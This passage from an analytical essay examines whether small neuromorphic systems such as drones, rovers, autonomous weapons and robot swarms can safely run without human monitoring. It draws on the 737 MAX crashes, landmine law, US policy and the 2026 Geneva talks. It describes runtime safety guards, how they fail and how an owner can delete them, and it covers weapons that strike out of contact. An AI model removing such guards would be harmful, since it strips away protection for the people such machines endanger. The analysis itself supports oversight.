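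The chip alone draws 0.95 watts, more than nine times the upper limit defined earlier for a milliwatt system. The motors need far more, because hovering takes 277 watts. The drone's battery holds about 27 watt-hours, enough for roughly six minutes in the air. A radio that drew 100 milliwatts throughout would shorten that flight by about an eighth of a second, so saving energy is no reason to leave a drone like this unmonitored.

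### Flights since then

Later projects have put spiking networks on smaller aircraft and given them harder tasks. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a survey of very small drones, describes how Stroobants and colleagues flew a palm-sized Crazyflie with a spiking controller that ran 500 times a second. The survey still calls the technique emerging, because on standard hardware a well-tuned conventional controller is often the better choice.

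The lightest example is a 26-gram robot butterfly. El Filali, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Spiking Neural Network Control of a Flapping-Wing Robot on Resource-Constrained Hardware*, steered it with 430 spiking neurons on an ordinary microcontroller that costs about $5. A software oscillator beats the wings 3.25 times a second, and the network only shifts the midpoint of each stroke to tilt or turn the robot. A person sets the desired angles by remote control. Running the network took 27 milliwatts, modestly less than the 33 an ordinary network took on the same microcontroller. The flight shows that a spiking network can steer an aircraft without a neuromorphic chip, so a manufacturer or government that tracked only sales of those chips would miss such systems.

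In *Towards bio-inspired visual navigation* (October 2026), Jiang, Zhou and Fang moved from controlling a drone's motion to finding its route. The drone had to find its own way to a target behind a row of obstacles. One spiking network estimates the distance to obstacles from an event camera, and a second condenses this into a short description of the scene. A third, the navigation network, combines the description with the drone's speed, acceleration and direction to the target, and picks the next point to fly to. The drone reached its target in seven of ten indoor flights and nine of ten outdoor ones. Jiang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the camera's narrow field of view and to poor distance measurements in the training data.

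Only the navigation network ran on Loihi, and the chip was plugged into a separate computer that exchanged data with the drone over a wireless link. The other two networks were simulated on an onboard Jetson GPU computer, and a conventional camera tracked the drone's position. Excluding idle power, Jiang and colleagues measured 0.81 millijoules per inference for the navigation network on Loihi and 3.02 for an ordinary network on the Jetson in its power-saving mode. For the networks that interpret the camera data, they only estimated the saving, by counting operations.

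This drone is the most capable of the group but also the least independent, because it loses its navigation if its wireless link fails and so can't fly a mission out of contact. That gives the low-capability argument some support, since the more demanding task did not fit on the neuromorphic hardware that the drone could carry. But the navigation network was on the ground because the Loihi stick does not work directly with the type of processor in the Jetson. The Delft drone carried the same kind of stick with a compatible computer, so a later version of this drone could probably navigate without the link.

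### A small network in charge of a kilogram

The Delft network contains no map and no information about obstacles or people, yet its output moves a one-kilogram drone with four spinning propellers. Each inference adds about 27 microjoules to the chip's energy use. In the 5 milliseconds before the next inference, the motors use about 1.4 joules, which is 50,000 times as much. The motors' energy use can't be inferred from the network's size because it depends on what the builder has connected to the output.

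The harm a failure can do depends on the machine's weight, speed and height. If the Delft drone lost power at 2.5 metres, it would hit the floor with about 24 joules. From 50 metres it would hit with up to 490 joules, ignoring air resistance. The robot butterfly's network also steers the whole aircraft, but a fall from 50 metres would give the butterfly at most 13 joules. MAVLab's *Fully neuromorphic vision and control for autonomous drone flight*, the Delft group's own summary, describes tiny drones as very safe and proposes them for greenhouses and warehouses. The safety claim is plausible because the drones weigh so little, and putting a much larger network on board would not make it less plausible.

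Capability still affects what kind of harm a drone can do. The Delft drone cannot search for a person or follow one, so the main danger is an accident close to where somebody chose to fly it. The navigation drone can reach a target on its own, so it could have an accident further away. Harm per failure in the formula given earlier therefore depends on physical energy as well as capability and authority.

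The Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software included a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS was a short set of rules with no learning, planning or perception beyond a few sensor readings, but it could move the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail. In October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

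Both crews were on board and at the controls. The Lion Air pilots raised the nose more than 20 times, and each time the MCAS software pushed it down again a few seconds later. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. The Ethiopian pilots knew about it and switched off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual wheel against the air pressure. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor in time and landed safely.

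The airliner case shows that a very simple controller can kill hundreds of people if it has enough authority, although an airliner carries vastly more energy than a drone and one case is not enough to estimate how often simple controllers fail. It also shows that a person who is watching can prevent the harm only with the right knowledge, a working control and enough time. A drone's operator may have very little time. A drone that loses thrust at 2.5 metres reaches the floor in 0.7 seconds, hardly long enough for a person to see the problem and react, even over a perfect link.

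### A guard in place of a watcher

A defender of unmonitored operation can reply that losing a monitor who is too slow to catch fast failures does little harm, as long as the device has a local safeguard that can catch them.

Sylvester Kaczmarek of Imperial College London has built a guard of this kind for neuromorphic robots. Kaczmarek describes it for a lunar rover in *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. A radio signal takes at least 2.5 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so nobody on Earth could stop the rover in time if an obstacle suddenly appeared.

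A spiking network proposes each action, and the guard, which runs on a separate microcontroller, handles it in three steps:

1. A monitor compares the rover's state and the proposed action with limits that an engineer has written down. For example, the speed must stay below 0.5 metres per second, the motor current below 5 amperes and the predicted time to a collision above 2 seconds.
2. If the action would break a limit, a second program, the shield, discards it and orders a safe manoeuvre instead, usually a stop.
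3. The shield holds the safe state for at least 2 seconds, so that control does not flick back and forth between the network and the guard.

The check typically takes 0.35 milliseconds. The guard is so simple that it can be tested far more thoroughly than the network. Kaczmarek ran each rule on more than 10,000 artificial states and tested every possible path through the shield, which has 5 states and 12 transitions. The safety case then depends on the guard and its sensors, so nobody has to prove that the spiking network always behaves well.

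For the main test, Kaczmarek connected a real Akida neuromorphic chip from BrainChip to a simulated rover. The simulation combined radiation faults, drifting sensors, a poor radio link and an attack on the lidar, which measures distances with a laser. The complete system finished its mission in 92 percent of 300 trials, compared with 43 percent for a plain spiking network and 35 percent for a conventional network. The guard intervened whenever an action broke a limit.

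It is unclear how much of this is due to the guard, because the complete system also had a network hardened against attacks, which the other two lacked, and no trial compared the same network with and without the guard. Zero breaches in 300 trials is also compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate of about one in 100, so a fleet that ran 300 missions a day might still have three breaches daily. Eight percent of the missions failed even though no limit was breached.

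### What fixed limits miss

A guard only protects against dangers that somebody anticipated. For example, a drone can keep to its speed limit and still cross a road at head height. Kaczmarek acknowledges that the limits are static and hand-written, and leaves updating them as hazards change to future work.

Even a known danger can be hard to detect reliably, as with the darkness in which the Delft drone failed. A guard could trigger a landing with a conventional height sensor whenever the event camera produced too few events. But the camera also produces few useful events during a steady hover, so this guard would keep interrupting normal flight. A separate light sensor would work better, but only if the designer had thought of darkness before the first flight.

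Guards also need reliable measurements. If the rover predicts collisions from its lidar, an attack that hides an obstacle from the network may hide it from the guard as well. Kaczmarek's tests assumed that the attacker could not reach the guard, and he names attacks on it as a next step. Boeing's MCAS resembled a local guard because it was a simple program that overrode the pilots when a reading crossed a limit. It caused two crashes because the reading was wrong. A guard that can override a system needs the same precautions as the system itself. Boeing later made MCAS compare two sensors and limited how often and how strongly it could act.

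A safe manoeuvre is easier to choose for a rover, which can stop, than for a drone. A drone that stops its motors falls, one that hovers has a few minutes of battery left, and one that lands may come down on a road. Slowing down also has a drawback for a drone with an event camera. In simulation, the navigation drone of Jiang and colleagues reached its target in all 48 trials at up to 2 metres per second but in only 45 of 48 at up to 0.5 metres per second. They attribute this to distant objects producing fewer events at low speed. A difference of three trials is too small to be conclusive, but a guard that slows such a drone for safety could make it worse at seeing obstacles.

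A guard that works perfectly may still leave the operator uninformed. Suppose a drone's camera slowly loses focus and its guard intervenes forty times a day. Without a report, the operator cannot tell this drone from one whose guard never intervenes, and every other unit with the same limits and camera may develop the same problem. Kaczmarek's guard records the broken limit, the rejected action and the action taken instead, in a log that reveals later tampering. Someone has to collect the log, or the drone has to send a summary. The number of interventions would easily fit in a daily message like the one the drone detector could send.

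Kaczmarek writes that complex and unusual situations still require a human operator, and tests how to help one. In a study with 90 participants, those who received the most detailed explanations of the network's output diagnosed 88.5 percent of faults correctly, compared with 61.2 percent for those who received none. A guard can therefore replace a remote watcher for failures that happen in milliseconds, but slow deterioration and unfamiliar surroundings still require a person and at least an occasional message.

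All of this assumes the owner wants the drone to be safe. An owner who wants it to hit somebody, as with an armed drone, can raise the limits or delete the guard.

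## Weapons that need only narrow perception

Weapons are the hardest case for the low-capability argument, whose third premise is that serious harm requires capability. A device that can only tell a tank from a truck will kill people if somebody connects its output to explosives.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage (that is, attack) targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition does not mention intelligence. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out, some autonomous weapons use no AI at all.

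### Mines and shells that pick their targets

A typical anti-personnel mine detects only pressure or a pull on a wire. A child can set it off as easily as a soldier can, and it can stay dangerous for decades after a war. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 5,757 people in 2023, according to the Landmine Monitor, a yearly count by campaign groups. Of the victims whose status was known, 84 percent were civilians. A mine is far less capable than a Speck chip, but it explodes without anyone's approval, and armies lay mines in huge numbers and leave them behind.

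Governments were already worried about uncontrolled mines in 1907, when a Hague convention allowed drifting contact mines at sea only if they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. A more detailed 1996 protocol on land mines belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Under the protocol, an army that lays anti-personnel mines by hand must either fence and mark the minefield and have soldiers monitor it, or use mines that disable themselves. At least 90 percent of these mines must self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

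The protocol therefore allows a timer in place of monitoring. A timer is crude, but it needs no radio and works however badly the mine distinguishes between people. Even so, ten out of 10,000 mines may still be live after four months. Many governments considered such limits inadequate and banned anti-personnel mines in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave.

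Sensor-fuzed munitions are more selective. SMArt 155, a German artillery shell, releases two smaller charges that scan the ground as they fall and fire at an object that resembles an armoured vehicle. A charge that finds no such object destroys itself. The gunner decides where and when to fire, but the sensor determines which vehicle is hit. Nobody can call the charge back, but it searches only briefly, over a small area the gunner has just chosen. A mine may apply its single test for years, by which time the people walking past may be farmers rather than soldiers.

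### Drones that finish an attack without their pilot

A pilot usually steers a small attack drone using video sent by radio, so an enemy who jams the radio can make the drone miss. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, gives this as the reason for building autonomous weapons, which could operate where communications are degraded or denied. These weapons are meant to work out of contact, whereas the Swedish drone detector did so as a side effect of saving energy and staying hidden.

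In the best-documented form of drone autonomy in Ukraine, a person chooses the target. The pilot marks it on the screen, and software steers the drone toward it for the last part of the flight, even if jamming cuts the video feed. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, estimated that this raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The estimate does not come from a published trial, but even a much smaller gain would explain why both armies want the software.

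On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked bombers at airbases deep inside Russia with drones it had smuggled into the country. According to the SBU, some of the drones lost their signal, and AI software kept them flying along a planned route. This is one side's account, and outsiders have no flight logs to check it against.

Reports from 2026 suggest that such weapons are spreading but rarely show what a particular drone did on its own. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) refers to growing reports that armies are testing and deploying them. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* relays a Reuters report of concerns about weapons with autonomous functions, under varying degrees of human oversight, in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Anews cautions that public information does not always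 show how involved a person was in an attack. A video of a strike, for example, may look the same whether a pilot or a program was steering.

The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that drones cause an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties. The estimate covers drones of every kind, including those that a pilot steers all the way, so it does not measure how many casualties are caused by drones that guide themselves.

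An army can also counter jamming without making its drones autonomous. Both armies fly drones that unreel a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the picture and the commands without radio. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but the pilot can see the target and turn the drone away until the last moment. An army that gives up the link to the pilot has usually weighed it against range, convenience or the number of pilots it can train.

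### The UN panel's report on Libya

An older case became famous as possibly the first attack on people by an autonomous drone. *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), a UN panel's report to the Security Council, describes how drones and other weapons hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar during fighting near Tripoli in March 2020. It names the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that dives into its target, made by the Turkish company STM. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to their operator, which gave them "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". The International Committee of the Red Cross reproduces the key passage in its teaching case *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

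The evidence establishes much less than the headlines suggested. According to Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021), the report indicates that a Kargu-2 was likely used, but the panel did not specify whether anyone was killed. The ICRC's teaching case notes that Haftar's forces suffered significant casualties, but the panel wrote of piloted drones and autonomous weapons together, so nobody can tell which caused them. Operators can also fly the Kargu-2 manually, as KPBS (2021) reported. STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

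The panel's sentence about programming describes what the weapons could do, but it does not show that a Kargu-2 picked its own target in any particular attack. Investigators could determine this from the drone's log or the testimony of the people who launched it, but neither is public.

### What disappears with the link

A pilot with a working picture can check the target before the strike. To see what this check is worth, take an invented detector that recognises 95 percent of military trucks and mistakes 2 percent of civilian trucks for military ones. It attacks every truck that it classes as military, on two different roads:

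| | Road at the front | Road to a town |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks that pass | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Military trucks among them | 900 | 20 |
| Military trucks attacked | 855 | 19 |
| Civilian trucks attacked | 2 | about 20 |
| Share of attacks that hit civilians | 0.2% | 51% |

The detector and its error rates are the same on both roads. If the front moves, or refugees begin to use the first road, the weapon's situation shifts from the left column towards the right one, and nothing in its output shows the change. A pilot would probably notice the refugees. A person can also recognise things the detector has no category for, such as soldiers trying to surrender.

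Pilots make mistakes too, especially when they are tired and the picture is poor. The US government argued in a 2018 paper, which the Congressional Research Service summarises, that automated identification can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. That is plausible where conditions match the developer's tests of the detector, but automated identification does not help much when conditions have changed and nobody is watching.

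The power to abort also matters in law. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. If a weapon is out of contact, its operator may learn that the target is not military but be unable to stop the attack.

Losing monitoring matters more the longer the time between the last human decision and the strike. Suppose jamming cuts the link three seconds before a drone reaches a tank that its pilot has marked. The pilot could hardly have prevented anything in that time, so in the formula given earlier, the share of harm that monitoring would prevent is close to zero. If the drone instead circles autonomously for half an hour looking for a tank, a school bus may arrive in the meantime, so the share is much larger, and it is larger still for a mine that waits for years.

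A one-way drone destroys its own memory when it explodes. If it has a link, the video is already in the pilot's control station, where an investigator can find it. If it has no link, the only record may be what the unit wrote down before launch, such as the time, the area and the type of target. Even that record helps, just as clearance teams depend on the records of mine locations that the 1996 mines protocol requires armies to keep. But a launch record cannot show why a drone struck a bus, and investigators may be unable to tell whether the cause was a bad order or a bad classification. The campaign groups in the Human Rights Watch statement list this erosion of accountability among their main concerns, along with unlawful killings and indiscriminate attacks.

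### Cheap weapons in large numbers

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued for about a decade that the greatest danger of these weapons is their number. Ten thousand piloted drones need thousands of trained people. If the drones need no supervision, a small group could launch all of them at once and kill as many people as a weapon of mass destruction would. In 2015 Russell and many other AI researchers signed an open letter predicting that autonomous weapons would be cheap to mass-produce and would eventually reach the black market. Two years later, he and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign organisation, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which palm-sized drones hunt down politicians and students.

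Russell's argument does not depend on capable machines. Each drone in the film could kill one person using only a narrow detector, and a defender of the low-capability argument could accept this description of the hardware. But the scale of the harm comes from the number of drones, and supervision is one of the few things that limit how many a group can use at once.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, answered the film in December 2017 with *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"*. He agreed that small armed drones are dangerous but found the scenario implausible. He doubted that governments would mass-produce drones for killing civilians, or that terrorists could obtain thousands of military-quality ones. He also pointed out that defenders already have countermeasures against small drones. Small batteries also limit the drones' range. The one-kilogram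 Delft drone stays in the air for about six minutes, so an attacker would have to bring thousands of them close to the victims without anybody noticing.

The war in Ukraine has provided evidence for both sides. Cheap drones now cause most of the casualties there, and factories make them by the million, so doubts about mass production now look mistaken. Jamming, a common countermeasure, does not stop a drone that needs no radio link. But both armies hang nets over roads and shoot drones down, which works whether or not there is a pilot. They also have factories, supply lines and trained crews, which a small terrorist group lacks. The war therefore shows that the weapons are effective in the hands of states, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a few people could use them to commit a massacre. Before the 2026 treaty talks, the UN human rights office warned that autonomous weapons which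 target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals, Anews reported.

### What a neuromorphic chip would add

It is unclear whether any weapon in service uses a neuromorphic chip. Armed forces have funded research on these chips, but the projects described here are not fielded weapons. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded IBM's neuromorphic chip TrueNorth, and in 2024 the US Air Force Research Laboratory gave BrainChip a contract for work on radar signals. Manufacturers seldom name the processors in their products. STM, for example, advertises "machine learning" and "real-time image processing" for the Kargu-2, according to KPBS, but either could run on many kinds of chip.

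For a drone that attacks within minutes, the choice of chip makes little difference, because the motors use nearly all the power. Replacing the Loihi chips on the Delft drone with a Jetson Nano running the same network would shorten the flight by about two and a half seconds. Conventional processors already keep drones on their targets in Ukraine, so an army has little reason to wait for neuromorphic ones. An event camera may handle fast movement better, but the Delft drone, which used one, could not land in the dark.

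The power saving would matter much more for a weapon that lies in wait, since a neuromorphic chip like the one in the Swedish detector can run for months on one battery. Mines already wait for years, but their sensors are very simple. A milliwatt system could let a weapon wait for a long time and still tell some vehicles apart, responding to an army truck but ignoring a tractor.

Such a weapon might spare many of the people whom ordinary mines kill. It might also tempt armies to leave weapons in places where they would not lay mines today, and for longer. Over six months a ceasefire may begin, villagers may return, and a relief agency may take over the enemy's trucks. The network's error rates from the test range would then be a poor guide to who gets hurt. A short daily message would use almost no energy, as with the drone detector, but an army that wants to hide the weapon has reason to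 keep it from transmitting. A timer that disables the weapon would still work, and the mines protocol offers a precedent for requiring one.

### What US policy requires

The Congressional Research Service notes that Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports. The directive requires that they be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgment may consist of deciding when, where and why to launch a weapon, without controlling it in flight. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. This is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, unless deciding to launch counts as being in the loop.

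The level of scrutiny depends on who selects the target. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it only attacks individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. A drone that finishes an attack on a tank its pilot has marked is therefore semi-autonomous, while one that searches for any tank of that model is autonomous. Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend a manned base against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, but must now notify Congress of any waiver.

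The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, so a developer has to plan for a lost link. The weapon must complete its attack within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or get further input from the operator. A weapon out of contact cannot get that input, so it has to break off by itself, and the limits on time and area serve as a safeguard on the weapon itself.

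Other requirements fit such a weapon less well. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, but no operator can do this for a drone that receives no signals. The directive also requires a monitoring regime before fielding, to catch changes in surroundings, data or use that could lead to failures. This requirement is more practical, because the army can monitor the type of weapon through test flights and units' launch records, without a live link to each drone.

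Mines are exempt from the directive. A weapon that used a spiking network to watch for a certain type of vehicle might avoid the senior review if the department classed it as a mine. The mines protocol would still apply, since the United States is a party to it, but its strictest limits concern anti-personnel mines, and this weapon would target vehicles.

The policy may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House 2026), which orders an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department has issued the new text. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle. A week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary with concerns that a rapid update might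 compress testing or weaken commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. At the end of September, the secretary announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, according to The Straits Times.

The White House memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. A single-use weapon without a communications link meets this definition only before launch, or across the whole fleet, since engineers can correct the next batch. Another clause instructs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on. An army has good reason to demand this, since a supplier could otherwise switch off its weapons during a battle. But the clause rules out remote locks for stopping stolen weapons unless the government, rather than the manufacturer, holds the keys.

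### The law of armed conflict and the talks in Geneva

No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons, but the general law of armed conflict applies to them. Anews summarises that law as requiring the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. A narrow detector can help distinguish civilians from combatants if the two look different to its sensor. It cannot weigh the value of destroying a tank against the lives of people in the house next door, so a commander has to make that judgment before launch, for every place where the weapon might strike. The longer and further the weapon searches, the less the commander can know about those places.

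Governments have discussed more specific rules under the CCW for over a decade, but they had trouble even agreeing on what they were discussing. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that "autonomous weapons" still has no settled meaning. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on a description that covers any combination of weapons and technological components that, operating together, can identify, select and engage a target with lethal results and without intervention by a human operator.

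In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari finds this description very broad. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, but under the new wording a networked sensor may count as part of an autonomous weapon simply because it can contribute to an attack. The sensor might then need a legal review under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol, which obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful. The Swedish drone detector only raises an alarm, but on this reading, a network link to an air-defence gun could make it part of a weapon without any change to the chip.

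The experts' report went to the CCW's five-yearly review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Political support for a treaty was broad. According to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 163 countries had voted for a resolution on the subject at the UN on 29 October. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. According to Khaama Press, the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan for binding rules, which around 100 countries supported. Ukraine, which has as much use for such weapons as any country, was among the states that supported or would have accepted a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

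The conference gave the expert group two years to develop an international instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that some delegations had objected to "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop". The experts will also recommend whether the result should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a "significant achievement", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). But the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

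The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. This would probably prohibit the drones in Russell's film but allow a drone that finishes an attack on a marked tank. A weapon that waits for months with a milliwatt detector would be harder to classify, because its predictability depends on whether its surroundings stay the same. The expert group's mandate runs until 2028. Until then, such a weapon comes under the general law of armed conflict, the existing rules on mines if it counts as one, and any policy its owner has adopted.

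## Large groups of small machines

Stuart Russell's warning about armed drones depends on their number, since each one could kill only one person. Large numbers might make harmless-looking devices dangerous too. If the devices exchange signals, the group may be able to do things no single device can. Even without signals, they may all fail at once because they are copies of each other.

### How 1,024 robots formed a star

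*Programmable self-assembly in a thousand-robot swarm* (Rubenstein, Cornejo and Nagpal, 2014) is the classic demonstration of what small machines can gain by working as a group. It describes 1,024 coin-sized robots, called Kilobots, that arrange themselves into shapes such as a star. They cost about $20 each, according to Scientific American's *1,000-Robot Swarm Created by Researchers*. At the time, only a few swarms had exceeded 100 robots, according to the Wyss Institute's *A self-organizing thousand-robot swarm*. A Kilobot moves on vibrating legs and can exchange messages only with robots within about three times its own diameter, so no robot can sense the whole group.

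All the robots run the same program, which includes a picture of the target shape. The procedure is roughly this:

1. The researchers place four robots by hand to mark the starting point, which has the number 0. Every other robot takes the lowest number among its neighbours and adds one, so its number shows roughly how far away it is.
2. The robots with the highest numbers, at the outer edge of the crowd, set off and follow the edge.
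3. A moving robot works out its position from its distances to neighbours that have already settled. Once inside the shape, it stops when it is about to leave again or comes up behind a robot with the same number.

Forming a shape took about twelve hours. Some robots were slow and others got stuck, so Rubenstein and colleagues added rules that let the group correct these problems. In *Autonomous robots* (2014), Nagpal said that tests with real robots helped the team recognise and prevent failures that occur at this scale, because simulation has limits.

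One Kilobot cannot form a star, so the group gained a capability, but it was a narrow one, and people chose the shape. In National Geographic's *A swarm of a thousand cooperative self-organising robots*, Rubenstein said he hoped to build robots that would reach a stretch of water and form a bridge without being given a picture of one, but that nobody really understood how.

The experiment also shows why anyone monitoring a swarm should watch it from outside as well as check its members. A single robot's log contains its own number, position and messages. An inspector who read only that log could not tell whether the group had formed a star, but a ceiling camera would show this immediately.

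### Swarms outdoors

*Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025) describes a trial held near Bordeaux on 9 and 10 April 2025, in wind that gusted up to 33 kilometres per hour. Each drone in the flock followed local rules. An attraction rule drew it towards its neighbours, and an alignment rule turned it in the direction they were flying. In one test, an additional drone acted as an intruder. Under the alignment rule, a drone that swerves away from an intruder also turns its neighbours, so the turn can spread to drones that the intruder never came near.

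This flock was not fully independent. Its position data came through a ground station, and a commercial control system handled take-off and landing and kept the drones inside the permitted area. According to Fraunhofer's *Innovation From Above* (2026), operators still generally control groups of drones centrally, over mobile networks.

A group can also cover for a missing member. Business Standard's *India tests edge-native drone swarms that adapt, decide and act* describes a simulated search in the Delhi region in which one drone had to leave because its battery was low, and the others divided its area among themselves. The account comes from the companies that ran the trial. According to Dstl, the British Army has experimented for eight weeks with a swarm of eight aircraft. In the largest demonstration of this kind, which is older, Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues (2023) flew 100 drones with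 separate destinations inside a circle of 125 metres radius, or about 490 square metres of ground for each drone. They also simulated 2,500 drones, and they say in *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones* that only money limits the number.

But the members of a flying swarm are often capable machines. *SwarmNxt* (2026) presents a research platform that flew up to six drones indoors. With depth perception switched on, its software used 95 percent of the graphics processor. Cornell University's Cross-Link Collective is a better example of weak units. *Entangled robotic matter with cohesive motion* (Kacapyr, 2026) describes dozens of small robots that have limited mobility alone but keep moving together. The designers relied on the robots' shape and physical contact instead of computation and messages.

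### Why ten thousand chips do not make one large network

A fleet of milliwatt systems can contain a lot of computing hardware, but communication between the devices is slow and uses a lot of energy. Ten thousand Speck chips contain about 3.3 billion neurons, more than the billion or so in Intel's Hala Point. A Speck chip processes a spike in 3.36 microseconds, but a spike meant for another device would have to go by radio. At LoRaWAN's longest range, a device may send one short message about every four minutes, nearly 80 million times as long as Speck takes to process a spike. Sending the message can also take 0.57 joules, enough to run Speck for 13 minutes at 0.70 milliwatts.

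Suppose a language model were spread over such devices, with one layer on each. (In reality, a layer would be far too large for a Speck chip.) A modest model passes about 4,000 numbers from each layer to the next for every word. At one byte per number and 45 bytes per message, each transfer would take about 90 messages, or more than six hours. A model with 32 layers would take over a week per word.

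Grouping small machines helps most with tasks they can do mostly independently, such as searching a forest or guarding a fence, because each unit has to send only its result. It helps very little with planning or writing, where every step depends on the results of many others. The low-capability argument therefore holds for groups better than one would expect from their total neuron count. Faster radios would ease the communication limit, but a Wi-Fi transmitter alone draws more than a milliwatt system's entire power budget.

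Coordination is difficult even for robots with better links. *Self-organizing nervous systems for robot swarms* (Weixu Zhu, Oğuz et al., 2024) explains that self-organised swarms are slow to reach decisions and hard to design or predict. The robots in that study instead organise themselves into a temporary hierarchy. This should also make monitoring easier, since a person watching the top robot can see much of what the group is about to do.

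### How far neuromorphic swarms have got

Nobody seems to have published a trial of a working swarm with a neuromorphic chip in every member. Existing work is mostly simulation, plus some spiking networks run on ordinary computers.

In *Spiking Neural Networks as a Controller for Emergent Swarm Agents*, Kevin Zhu, Mattson and colleagues (2024) simulated ten wheeled robots. Each had a single sensor that detected only whether another robot was in a narrow cone in front of it. The team wanted the robots to drive in a circle, although no robot could sense the circle. They put the same small spiking network in all ten, scored how circular the group's movement was, and used an evolutionary algorithm to change the network's weights, delays and connections over up to 1,000 generations.

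The spiking network worked, but a much simpler controller did almost as well. That controller has four numbers, which set a speed and a turning rate for each of the sensor's two readings. In four of five runs, the best spiking network scored only marginally higher. The group's behaviour therefore required very little from each robot.

In the later thesis *From Spikes to Swarms*, Zhu transferred the circling behaviour to real TurboPi ground robots. These are built around a Raspberry Pi, an ordinary small computer, so the swarm used spiking networks but probably not neuromorphic hardware. In *Emergent communication enhances foraging behavior in evolved swarms*, Jimenez Romero, Yegenoglu and colleagues (2023) found that swarms controlled by spiking networks foraged better once communication had evolved among their members. *Event-Driven Spiking Neural Networks for Emergent Robotic Swarm Behavior*,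 by Turqueti, daCunha and colleagues, presents a swimming robot modelled on a manta ray and describes how several would coordinate through pulses of sound, but gives no results for a swarm.

Fleets of machines that work separately are closer to use. Navy STP's *Chromologic LLC Spotlight* (2026) describes a surveillance camera with a spiking network that distinguishes drones from birds, and mentions deploying 50 of them. If all 50 run the same weights, they will have the same blind spots, as the Swedish detectors do.

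### One failure a day, or ten thousand

Army ants sometimes fall into the same circling pattern as Zhu's robots and march until they die. Each ant follows its normal rule, so a check of any single ant would find nothing wrong. These failures come from interaction, but identical devices can also fail together without exchanging signals.

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, looks for common-cause failures in groups of components with the same purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. The sensors in a mass-produced fleet may share all four.

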